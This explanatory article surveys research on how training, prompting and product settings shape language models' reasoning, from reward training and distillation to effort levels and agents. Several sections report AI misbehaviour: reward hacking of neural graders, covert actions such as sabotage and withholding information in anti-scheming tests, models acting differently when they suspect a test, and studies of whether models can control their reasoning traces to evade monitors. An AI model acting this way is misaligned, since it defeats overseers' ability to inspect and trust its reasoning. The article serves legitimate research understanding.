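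In tests by Yue and colleagues, reward-trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its reward-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. The researchers conclude that the training made good reasoning routes more frequent but added no new ones and eliminated some existing ones. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

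Repeated attempts at a mathematics problem can also reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning chains for the hardest problems that the models could still solve. The base model produced at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 grade-school problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes a similar point using 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reward training but solved afterwards. Before that training, the model could already solve every one of them within 64 attempts.

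Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, produced a counterexample. They invented a programming language for a puzzle based on Manufactoria, an old browser game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in it. A Qwen model with four billion parameters solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress, as the theory predicts when every attempt in a group fails. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, but by then the model had begun to produce complete solutions, at a rate well below 1%. They then returned to rewarding only complete solutions. Accuracy barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose sharply until the model solved the whole set.

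This is good evidence that rewards can produce a route that the starting model practically never takes. Failing 128 times on each of 100 test problems doesn't prove that the starting model had no chance of success, but it suggests an average success rate below roughly 1 in 4,000, which is low enough to treat the route as absent in practice. The researchers specified what counted as progress and when the rule changed, and left the strategy for solving the puzzle to the training.

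*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It found that reward training could build new complex skills, but only if the model already had enough of the component skills. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that rewards select among existing routes where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new ones near the limit of its ability.

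Rewards can also make a model prefer one available route over another. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that a model trained with rewards to write formal proofs favoured proofs that split into subtasks of similar size and avoided those with most of the work on one side. The paper's explanation is that lopsided proofs are harder for the model to complete, so they succeed less often and earn less reward. The divisibility example shows the same mechanism.

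### Learning when to take a step

If reward training mostly rearranges existing steps, prompting the right step at the right moment should give much of the benefit without retraining the base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a system that does this. They used nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model made from it. Four of the reasoning models, all from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, came from reward training. Another four were distilled, meaning developers fine-tuned them on traces written by DeepSeek-R1. The last, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

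The construction has three stages.

- *Finding the kinds of step.* The researchers recorded each reasoning model's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes text, and averaged them over each sentence. A small auxiliary network then sorted the sentences into between 5 and 15 categories. Another language model named these, but did not choose them.
- *Building a vector for each kind.* The researchers ran the reasoning model's traces through the base model and marked the places where the two would have written different next tokens. For every category they trained a vector, a list of numbers to add to the base model's activations, so that at those places it would write what the reasoning model had written. The base model's own parameters stayed the same.
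- *Running the hybrid.* The base model writes the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside. Where they agree on the next token, nothing happens. Where they disagree, a classifier reads the reasoning model's activations, decides which kind of step is due, and adds the matching vector to the base model.

The vectors therefore represent how to take a step, and the classifier represents when. If the base model already knows the steps, the hybrid should come close to the reasoning model. The measure is the share of the gap in accuracy that it closes:

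$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}.$$

On average, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the reward-trained models. The paper's headline average for the distilled models is 11%, but the individual results average 11% over two of the three test sets and about 8.5% over all three. The difference between the two kinds of training is large either way.

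The cleanest comparison is between the three models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives their percentage accuracy on 500 competition problems.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's own accuracy | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | rewards | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | examples | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 |
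| QwQ-32B | examples, then rewards | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 |

The hybrids for reward-trained models applied vectors at only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues also showed that the choice of step and the content of the vectors both matter, by deliberately breaking the construction using one small and one large reward-trained model. Replacing the right category with a random one cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Using random vectors pushed recovery below zero, meaning the hybrid did worse than the base model alone.

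Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while imitation can teach new steps. If so, developers could reasonably use rewards to bring out a method the base model sometimes uses, but would need examples to teach one it doesn't know. Gandhi and colleagues' work with Llama supports this, as does Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation extends what a model can solve.

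The 76% figure needs some care, though, because recovery was highest for the smallest models, where reward training had achieved little. The model with half a billion parameters had gained only nine points on the competition problems, and its hybrid recovered nearly all of them. For the two largest reward-trained models, the hybrids recovered between 49% and 60% of the gains on the two harder test sets, leaving about half unexplained. The missing part could include new steps or finer timing than a dozen categories can express.

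The low figure for distilled models also has more than one possible explanation. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture steps that the base model can already perform. Writing style could also contribute, because a hybrid that has to reproduce R1's style as well as its method has a harder task. Kou and colleagues found that R1-Distill-32B writes "wait" more than three times per thousand tokens, while its base model and Open-Reasoner-Zero almost never do. The distilled steps are also new only to the student model, since they come from R1, which was itself trained with both examples and rewards.

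Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. Kou and colleagues say they could not test reward training at the scale of the leading companies. Venhoff and colleagues note that their categories are biased towards numerical work. It is unknown whether a model learns to plan a legal argument in the same way.

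Undisclosed training data is the more awkward limitation, because the question is what a model knew beforehand. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of one set of problems when given only the question, and none when they used the R1 template. They suspect that its developers had trained it on questions joined to their answers. If so, some of the large gains on Qwen models come from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that even the problems used in R1-Zero's reward training came from unknown sources. Outsiders can run DeepSeek-V3-Base and see that it reflects, but they can't search its training text to find out where it learned to do this.

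### Rewarding the steps

The obvious way for a developer to gain more control over the steps is a process reward, which scores the steps themselves. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding steps with rewarding answers on grade-school math problems and found that both led to about the same share of wrong answers. But to get few faulty steps behind right answers, they needed human feedback on steps or a learned grader that approximated it. With such methods, they reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% for the best earlier system.

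A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to competition problems. They trained one grader on these and another on final answers only, then had each pick the best of many solutions to a problem. The step grader's picks were right 78% of the time, and the answer grader's 72%. This showed that judging steps helps to select a good route from solutions the model had already written, since the graders didn't change the model itself.

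Large-scale training then mostly relied on checking final answers. DeepSeek-AI used no neural graders, for either answers or steps, on R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had observed that models learn to exploit such graders during long training. In this problem, known as reward hacking, the score rises but the work does not improve. A program that compares final answers is much harder to fool. Retraining the graders to keep up would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

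Step rewards may be less necessary than they seemed, at least for getting right answers. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a 2025 theoretical result by Jia and colleagues that, in some settings, learning from answers alone is no harder than learning with feedback on intermediate steps, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the chain. That factor can still be very large in practice, and the result concerns the difficulty of learning, not whether a person would accept the steps.

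Partial credit is still valuable when no attempt succeeds, as in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. They scored each finished program by the number of tests it passed, without looking at the reasoning. They chose programming partly because grading the steps of a mathematical argument is expensive and hard to scale. This approach gives developers denser feedback without prescribing how the system reasons.

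Even a process reward, which scores a model's reasoning steps, favours one correct route over another only if the developer builds that preference into the grader. The model can then learn to write whatever steps the grader scores highly. Penalising unwanted thoughts can change what a model writes in its reasoning trace without changing its behaviour.

### Training a model to reason from a written policy

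Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, specifies the material that a model's reasoning should draw on. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Deliberative Alignment* to get models to recall the company's written safety policies and think about how they apply before answering a risky request. Earlier methods used such policies to label good and bad answers but never showed the model the text.

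The method starts with imitation. The developers give a reasoning model a request and the relevant part of the policy, and ask for a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones. They then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, chains of thought and answers, so the model has to supply the policy from memory to reproduce them.

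In the reward training that follows, a grader with access to the policy scores the model's answers without seeing its chain of thought. Guan and colleagues hid the chain because rewarding its content might teach the model to write deceptive reasoning. The examples thus encourage a certain kind of reasoning route, but the reward depends only on the answer. In terms of Kou and colleagues' experiment, nothing in this second stage guarantees that the taught habit will last, except that it presumably helps with the answers.

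The resulting models resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, better than earlier ones did and refused fewer harmless requests. Both stages contributed to the improvement. The method needed no human-written chains because the models produced all the examples.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, later applied the method to a harder problem. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on a policy against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or sabotaging a task. In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

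That is a large change in behaviour, and it held in situations the training had not covered. The interpretation is less certain, because the traces often mentioned that the situation might be a test. By altering the traces, the researchers found that awareness of a possible test reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models getting better at recognising tests, but the experiments could not measure exactly how much. A trace that cites the policy is also only weak evidence that the policy decided the answer, because the training examples had taught the model to write such citations. As reward training goes on, models also tend to become less able to follow instructions about their own reasoning, which affects later attempts to steer the trace.

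## Experiments in which a model is told how to reason

The easiest way to influence a model's reasoning route is to request one in the prompt, because this requires no retraining. The prompt can specify the wording of the reasoning trace or the method of solution. Wording is much easier to test, because a short program can check whether a word appears in the trace, while recognising a method takes a judge who understands the problem.

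### Rules for the wording of the trace

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, March 2026) introduced CoT-Control, a collection of 14,076 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an established test, such as the graduate-level science questions of GPQA or the software repairs of SWE-Bench, with a rule for the chain of thought. Some rules forbid something, such as writing "chromosome" while reasoning about genetics. Others require the model to add something, such as a given word after every sentence, or to change its style, such as by writing only in lowercase. The score, called chain-of-thought controllability, is the share of chains of thought that obey their rule.

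The researchers were hoping for low scores, because companies read reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour, and that works less well if a model can edit its reasoning at will. A developer who wants to specify how a model reasons would hope for high scores, but can use the same measurements.

The researchers tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. OpenAI, which collaborated on the study, says in its summary, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, that the current frontier models in the group scored from 0.1% to 15.4%. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 36.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

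The models followed the rules much more often when the rules applied to their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 61.9% of the time in its answers and 2.7% in its trace. Misunderstanding the rules can't explain such a gap, and the traces show that models often understood them. The Decoder describes a case in which GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR", a logical operation. It used the word several times, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times.

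Some models also discussed the rule in the trace, even when the instruction forbade them to mention it. This alone can make them fail, for example when a model told to avoid the word "chromosome" writes it while reminding itself of the rule.

### What raises and lowers the score

In two families of open models, larger models followed instructions about how to reason somewhat more often, though the gains levelled off at the larger sizes. Compliance fell with longer reasoning and with harder problems. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning traces are less controllable when the model needs them to reach the right answer. They suggest that a model can answer easy questions without the text, which leaves it free for other uses. However, they compared difficulty levels only on Claude models and consider that too little evidence for a clear conclusion.

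Longer traces may break a rule more often partly because they contain more sentences in which to break it. If a model follows a rule in 99 out of 100 sentences, about 90% of 10-sentence traces will follow it throughout, compared with about 5% of 300-sentence traces.

Reward training had the largest effect. The researchers tested successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model, as its developers trained it with rewards on mathematics, and its controllability fell by more than a factor of ten. Controllability also fell after reasoning training in all four model families they examined. A plausible reason is that the model is rewarded for right answers but not for obeying rules about its trace, so nothing in the training preserves that ability as the rest of the model's writing changes.

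Chen and colleagues also tried to improve the existing models' scores. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning raised its score by up to four percentage points. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the rules used in the search, but the improved prompts helped little with new types of rule.

### An earlier test with open models

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar gap five months earlier. Its benchmark has 300 items, each combining a question in mathematics, science or common-sense reasoning with one of six instructions about the trace: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a given disclaimer, wrap the reasoning in JSON (a format for structured data), write only in capitals, or use no commas. On average, six open models followed the instructions 15.6% of the time when they applied to the trace and 57.3%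 when they applied to the answer.

Compliance varied widely around the average, depending on the instruction. No model ever followed an instruction to write its trace in JSON or capitals, but DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in the requested language every time. Kwon and colleagues did not test whether the language reward in R1's training caused this, but that explanation would fit the general picture that a model controls the features of its trace that training rewarded.

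Even the 15.6% includes some compliance that would have happened without the instructions. The researchers set each word limit so that an uninstructed model would stay under it on 20% of its attempts, and English was one of the seven possible languages. If each of the six instructions is equally common, a model that ignored them all and always reasoned in English would still score about (20% + 14%) / 6, or nearly 6%.

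Every model also followed instructions about its reasoning trace more often on the question sets it answered more accurately, which agrees with the finding on difficulty in CoT-Control. Giving the models another turn to reflect on their reasoning did not easily fix their failures to follow these instructions.

### One word at the start

Chen and colleagues wrote that they did not understand why control over the trace was so low. In October 2026, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis proposed a partial explanation in *The First Few Tokens Matter*. They found that when a trace broke its rule, it very often did so at the first word.

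With no rule about how to reason, the open model Qwen3-32B gave the token "Okay" a 99.89% probability of starting its reasoning, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think gave it 99.52%. Nearly all of the remaining probability was on "Alright". Starting with "Okay" breaks a rule to write in capitals, reason in Spanish or number sentences. Van Deventer and colleagues examined four rules that apply from the first token, including capitals and numbered sentences, and about 98% of the failed traces broke the rule at that token.

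Adding a rule to the prompt barely changed the opening. "Okay" still had a probability of 99.40% in Qwen and 98.48% in OLMo. All openings other than "Okay" and "Alright" had a combined probability of 0.16% in Qwen and 0.23% in OLMo, or about two in a thousand attempts.

In both models and for all four rules, the instruction raised the probability of openings that obeyed the rule. The combined probability of those openings still stayed below 0.25%, so they almost never appeared in the traces. A trace can therefore break a rule even when the instruction has made obeying it more likely.

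Van Deventer and colleagues tested whether the opening caused the low compliance by changing it. In one experiment, they began the trace with a few tokens from an example that obeyed the rule and let the model continue. Even a single token raised compliance substantially. In another, they only prevented the model from starting with "Okay" or "Alright" and let it choose a different first token. The table gives average compliance over eight rules, on a scale from 0 to 1.

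| Model | Rule only | Usual openings forbidden | Usual openings forbidden, plus a compliant example in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.078 | 0.254 | 0.490 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 0.029 | 0.225 | 0.374 |

To explain how one word could decide the style of a whole trace, Van Deventer and colleagues suggest that a conventional opening may establish a pattern that the following text continues. They did not test this explanation separately.

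The explanation is also incomplete, since average compliance was still only about a quarter of the maximum after they removed the usual openings. They examined finished models, so their experiments don't show whether the first word becoming more fixed caused the fall in control that Chen and colleagues saw during reward training.

Results differed for rules about leaving something out. Opening with "Okay" does not break a rule against the word "chromosome", and writing the first tokens for the model had comparatively little effect on its success at omitting a word. In a separate comparison of 12 models, those that were good at one kind of addition or restyling tended to be good at the others (the average rank correlation was 0.61, on a scale from −1 to 1). Success at the two omission rules was also correlated, at 0.74, but the average correlation between omission and the other kinds of rule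 was −0.29.

With only 12 models, these correlations are descriptive, but together with the interventions they suggest that adding and restyling require different abilities from omitting. So a developer who gets a model to number its steps can't assume it will also leave out a consideration when asked. A single controllability score averages over these abilities, and Van Deventer and colleagues recommend reporting omission separately.

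### Control that a little training brings back

Most failures on CoT-Control came from models that nobody had trained for the task. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 20 billion parameters on traces that followed instructions, and its score on their benchmark, ReasonIF, rose from 0.11 to 0.27. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in work for the testing organisation METR, tested whether such training carries over to other instructions. He fine-tuned four open models on 240 examples each, using ReasonIF's instructions, and their average score on CoT-Control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

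Both benchmarks include a rule about capitals. Without that rule, the average gain was 5.0 percentage points instead of 5.9, so most of the gain came from rules the models had not practised. Nishimura-Gasparian infers that the ability was already latent, because so few examples could hardly have taught a new skill. The interventions on the first token also support this inference. He warns that changes to training could accidentally increase models' control over their reasoning.

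Scores had been rising across OpenAI's models before anyone set out to raise them. Nishimura-Gasparian cites 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. Chen and colleagues relay a suggestion that GPT-5.1 gained control because it had learned to adjust how long it reasons, a skill that might carry over to other features of the trace. At Anthropic, by contrast, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored far higher than the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. A CoT-Control researcher guessed that the later models had received more reward training, and that Anthropic might have trained the earlier ones partly on the content of their traces.

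It is easy to misread these figures without knowing how long the traces were. GPT-5.2 scored 15.4% on CoT-Control overall, but The Decoder, citing an OpenAI system card, reports a score of 0.2% for the same model on traces of 10,000 characters.

Not every frontier model still has low controllability. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning trace better than its predecessor did, and Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives Astra's score as 60.9% for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The open model GLM-5.2, given only the rule in its prompt, complied 50.0% of the time in tests by Van Deventer and colleagues, although most of their questions were easier than those in CoT-Control.

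The effect of reward training now looks less uniform as well. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI research which found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase controllability. This contradicts any general rule that reward training lowers controllability, but not the measurements on OLMo-3-7B. The behavior that training rewards and the text the model learned from beforehand may well matter more than the amount of training.

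### The same reasoning in capitals

Even if a model obeyed every rule about its wording, its developer would know little about whether the rules had changed how it solves problems.

Nishimura-Gasparian's method of making training examples shows why. He first let each model reason about a question without any rule, then edited the result. He capitalized every letter for the capitals rule, deleted the commas for the comma rule, and had another model translate the trace for the language rule. The edited examples followed their rules but contained the same reasoning steps. On the earlier question about numbers divisible by 3 or by 5, a capitalized version of Route A would still subtract the overlap.

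Rules about content can also leave the method unchanged. In one of his tests, a model had to solve a physics problem that involved Heisenberg's uncertainty principle without using the word "uncertainty". It complied by never naming the principle. If someone had banned the word to make the model find another approach, the model would have complied fully but might still have used the same approach.

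A rule meant to change only a model's wording can also change its method of reasoning. After fine-tuning, one model obeyed an instruction to put "meow" between its words, but its trace no longer contained any coherent reasoning. A compliance score can't show whether the method survived, changed or disappeared. Finding out requires comparing the steps with those the model writes without a rule.

Failure is just as hard to interpret. When Nishimura-Gasparian asked one model to reason in French about a simple mathematics problem, it wrote that it should reason in French but then did not. The model may have been unable to follow the rule, or a habitual opening may have led it to reason as usual, so the failure does not show that it considered French and decided against it. For many failures in Qwen and OLMo, the interventions support the habitual-opening explanation, because the same models did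 much better once they had started differently.

An experimenter would have to rule out these simpler causes before treating a failure as evidence of a preference. They could check that the model can follow the rule in its answer, that it can follow the rule in the trace after a suitable first word, and that it still breaks the rule when neither obstacle is present. Even then, consistently breaking the rule would show a tendency, and calling that tendency a choice would need further argument.

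### A model that already has the algorithm

Telling a model which method to use tests more directly whether developers can specify its reasoning route. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Apple researchers gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

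A short recursive procedure solves it. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1.$$

Three disks take 7 moves, and ten disks take 1,023. The procedure is equally simple at every size, but the number of steps roughly doubles with each added disk.

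The models solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles with few disks and failed almost completely on those with many. Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm in the prompt, so the models no longer had to discover a solution and only had to execute the steps. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. The researchers took this as evidence that the models were weak at carrying out exact steps.

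Critics replied that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out a long answer. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the models had to write out every move and that some of them said they were stopping because the list was too long. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models did well. He also noted that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen had written the reply with the help of an AI model and later described it as a joke that contained errors, but he was right that some of the puzzles were unsolvable.

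The limit on output explains only some of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. The solution for 13 disks has 8,191 moves. At about 10 tokens per move, listing them all takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the roughly 64,000 the models could write. But the solution for 10 disks takes only about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size.

Small errors could account for more of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all 1,023 moves without a mistake on about 36% of attempts. At 99% per move, the chance is about 1 in 30,000, so a model that follows the prescribed algorithm but slips on average once in a hundred moves would almost always fail. Small errors don't explain everything either, because Shojaee and colleagues found that models began to reason less as the puzzles approached the size at which they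 failed, even with plenty of tokens left.

Later work separated some of these causes. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) had models solve the Tower of Hanoi in smaller portions, which reduced the burden of a long reply, but the models still struggled at around eight disks. When the researchers kept only the solvable versions of the river puzzle, models handled very large ones.

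In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025), a program controlled the procedure and asked a language model for one move at a time. Each request contained the strategy and the current position of the disks, and the program repeated it until one answer had a large enough lead over the others. The system solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. A language model that is given an algorithm may thus execute it unreliably over a long trace, but a program that enforces the same algorithm step by step can make the system almost certain to follow the overall route.

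These results don't show which method a model used when it succeeded. The shortest solution to the standard Tower of Hanoi puzzle is unique, so every method that wastes no moves produces the same list of moves. One such method needs no recursion. It moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A model that was given the recursive procedure but used this rule instead would still be scored as fully correct.

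### Letting the model write the plan

A developer can also require the model to make a plan but let it decide what the plan contains. Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024) did this in *Self-Discover*, which appeared before the first reasoning models. They wrote 39 short descriptions of ways to think, such as breaking a problem into parts or examining it critically. They then gave the model a few examples of each type of task, without the answers. The model selected the descriptions that seemed useful, adapted them to the task, and turned them into a structured plan with blanks. It then filled in the blanks for every question of that type.

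For divisibility questions, a plan might have had blanks for the multiples of the first number, the multiples of the second, the overlap and the total. That plan would have committed the model to Route A, even though no person had mentioned it. The model wrote the plan itself, using a menu and a procedure that people had prescribed.

The method raised the scores of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 on difficult reasoning tests by as much as 32% over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Plans composed by one model also helped other models. The gain in accuracy shows that composing and filling in a plan was useful, but not that the model relied on each part of the plan, because a model can fill in a blank with a correct number without using it afterward.

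### How to tell whether an instruction changed the method

To measure whether a model follows a given method, researchers need a way to recognise methods in text. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents one that draws its list of behaviours from the reasoning traces themselves instead of using a fixed list. A language model compares traces that two reasoning models wrote for the same question and describes the differences. It then marks those features in further traces, and a simple statistical classifier learns to use the marks to predict which model wrote each trace. Whenever the classifier makes a mistake, the language model looks for more differences.

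In tests on 12 open models, the procedure was 80% to 100% accurate at identifying which of two models had produced a trace when the two differed substantially in size, origin or specialisation. Many of the features concerned method. The largest of the Qwen3 models more often checked whether an approach suited the problem, while smaller ones reasoned in circles or kept switching between hypotheses. A model specialised in programming sometimes solved mathematics problems by writing Python functions.

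When the researchers brought the reasoning style of smaller Qwen3 models closer to that of the largest one at the time of answering, accuracy on GPQA rose by 3.3% to 5.7%. So a model's habitual way of reasoning can be influenced after training, and this can affect its accuracy. The gains were modest, however, and came from changing a broad style, not from specifying a sequence of steps.

To test whether a model uses a particular method when told to, an experimenter could use problems with more than one known solution. Van Deventer and colleagues used an evaluation of this kind for another purpose. Its physics questions are annotated with solution paths, each a set of theorems, and a second model judges from the trace which theorems the first model applied. An experimenter could ask the first model for one of those paths and count how often it appears in the trace.

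The count would need a comparison with what the model does unprompted. Suppose that a model takes Route A on 80% of its attempts at the divisibility question and Route B on the other 20%. If it takes Route A 85% of the time after an instruction to do so, its compliance looks high, but the instruction has changed very little. Asking for Route B is more informative, and the quantity to measure is

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{B} \mid \text{told to use B}) - P(\text{B} \mid \text{no instruction}).$$

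A rise from 20% to 85%, an effect of 65 percentage points, would be good evidence that the instruction had changed the written method. An effect near zero would not show whether the model couldn't carry out Route B or just started the way it usually does. To tell which, the experimenter could write the first line of Route B for the model, as Van Deventer and colleagues did with single tokens, and see whether it continues. The experimenter would need other tests to find out whether the network computed the answer in the same way, because these measure only the written route.

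## What developers of deployed systems set and report

Someone who runs an open model can write the first line of its trace and see how the model continues. Customers of a commercial product usually can't do this and instead choose among settings the company offers, most of which affect how much the model reasons but give little direct control over its method.

### Effort levels

Effort settings come as named levels, such as "low" and "high". They are easiest to examine in gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models with 20 and 120 billion parameters that anyone can download. Ronacher points out that the level is a line in the system prompt, the text that software places ahead of the user's message. The line for the lowest level is "Reasoning: low". OpenAI trained the models to write short traces after that line and longer ones after the lines for higher levels.

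When an application changes the level in the middle of a conversation, the software has to redo the computations it had stored for the earlier text, because a line near the beginning has changed.

An effort level is therefore an instruction about the trace, like the rules about capitals and commas. Models often break those rules, but they follow effort levels because their developers trained them to. The level makes a certain trace length likely but doesn't guarantee it, and it doesn't specify the method. On the divisibility question, a model at high effort might check Route A with Route B, or it might do Route A twice.

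Some effort settings include instructions on how to reason. DwarfStar, a program for running DeepSeek's models, adds a paragraph to the system prompt at its maximum effort level. As Ronacher quotes it, the paragraph forbids shortcuts and tells the model to break the problem down and test its logic against edge cases and hostile scenarios. A user who selects this level is also asking for this way of reasoning, perhaps without knowing it.

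The names of effort levels don't correspond to a shared scale. For one published comparison, OpenAI ran GPT-6.2 Astra at "xhigh" and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Even within one company, the same name can mean different amounts of reasoning. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI notes that Astra's traces at medium effort were substantially shorter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort. An application that always requests "medium" can therefore get less written reasoning after a model upgrade, even if its developer changes nothing else.

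### Budgets, routers and models that set their own length

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 models, both from 2025, let developers set a token budget, which limits how many tokens the model can use for reasoning. Ronacher thinks such budgets were misleading because they made the amount of reasoning look like a property of the program that samples the tokens, when it depends mainly on what the model has learned. The program can stop a trace at 2,000 tokens, but it can't make the model plan its reasoning to finish by then.

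Companies have also automated the decision. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, it included a router that sent each message either to a fast model or to one that reasons at length. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation and on any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". A router has to choose before the reasoning starts, so it can only predict whether a question needs any. A short question that is harder than it looks may well go to the fast model.

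Other systems let the model that answers determine how much to reason. Gemini 2.5 had a budget value that did this, and Anthropic introduced a similar mode called adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Ronacher, the software for gpt-oss doesn't insert a marker that opens or skips the trace, so the model may write either one. Once a trace is open, the model ends it by writing another marker, whose probability depends on everything written so far. At this level, "the model decides how long to think" means that no person or outside program fixes the length. Training shaped the markers' probabilities, and an effort level can shift them.

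| Setting | Who determines the amount of reasoning | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort level | The user or application developer picks a level, and the model's training gives it its meaning | The exact length and usually the method |
| Hard token cap | The application developer | Everything up to the cap |
| Router | The company's router, sometimes influenced by the user's wording | The route of whichever model answers |
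| Adaptive thinking | The model, as its training has shaped it | Both length and method |

The company also decides which settings customers can use. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning switched off, but says it has no current plans to offer that option. One of its concerns is that when a model can do more without a reasoning trace, there is less for anyone to inspect.

### Workflows and agents

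Developers who build applications have more control, because they write the code around the model. In a workflow, that code fixes the steps. For example, a shop's refund program might use a model to classify the customer's message, look up the order, use the model again to check whether the shop's policy covers the case, and send the draft reply to an employee. The model can't skip the lookup or rearrange the steps. The system from the previous section that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi one move at a time was also a workflow.

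An agent gets a goal and a set of tools, and the model chooses each step. A refund agent might begin by looking up the order, checking the policy or asking the customer a question. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual loop. A program assembles a prompt from the goal, the tool descriptions and the results so far. The model writes its reasoning and requests an action. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met.

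The distinction is one of degree, because an agent's program still fixes which tools exist, what the model can remember, how often it may retry and when it must stop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* calls such control exogenous when it sits outside the trained model and endogenous when the model has learned it. Moving control outside the model makes a system easier to log, restrict and audit, but may make it less robust when it has to react to the results of its own actions.

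A program that controls a model from outside communicates with it through text, and small changes in that text, such as a new format for the tool descriptions, can change the model's behaviour even if the task is the same. A developer may therefore alter an agent's route unintentionally by tidying up the prompt.

OpenAI's advice for its newer models mostly concerns goals and limits. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* summarises the company's guide to the model it released on 17 November 2026. For long tasks, the guide recommends that developers describe the outcome they want and name the decisions that need the user. Its sample prompts include instructions to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and carry on, but to check before doing anything destructive or irreversible. Such a prompt sets a few points where the model must stop and lets it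 choose the route between them.

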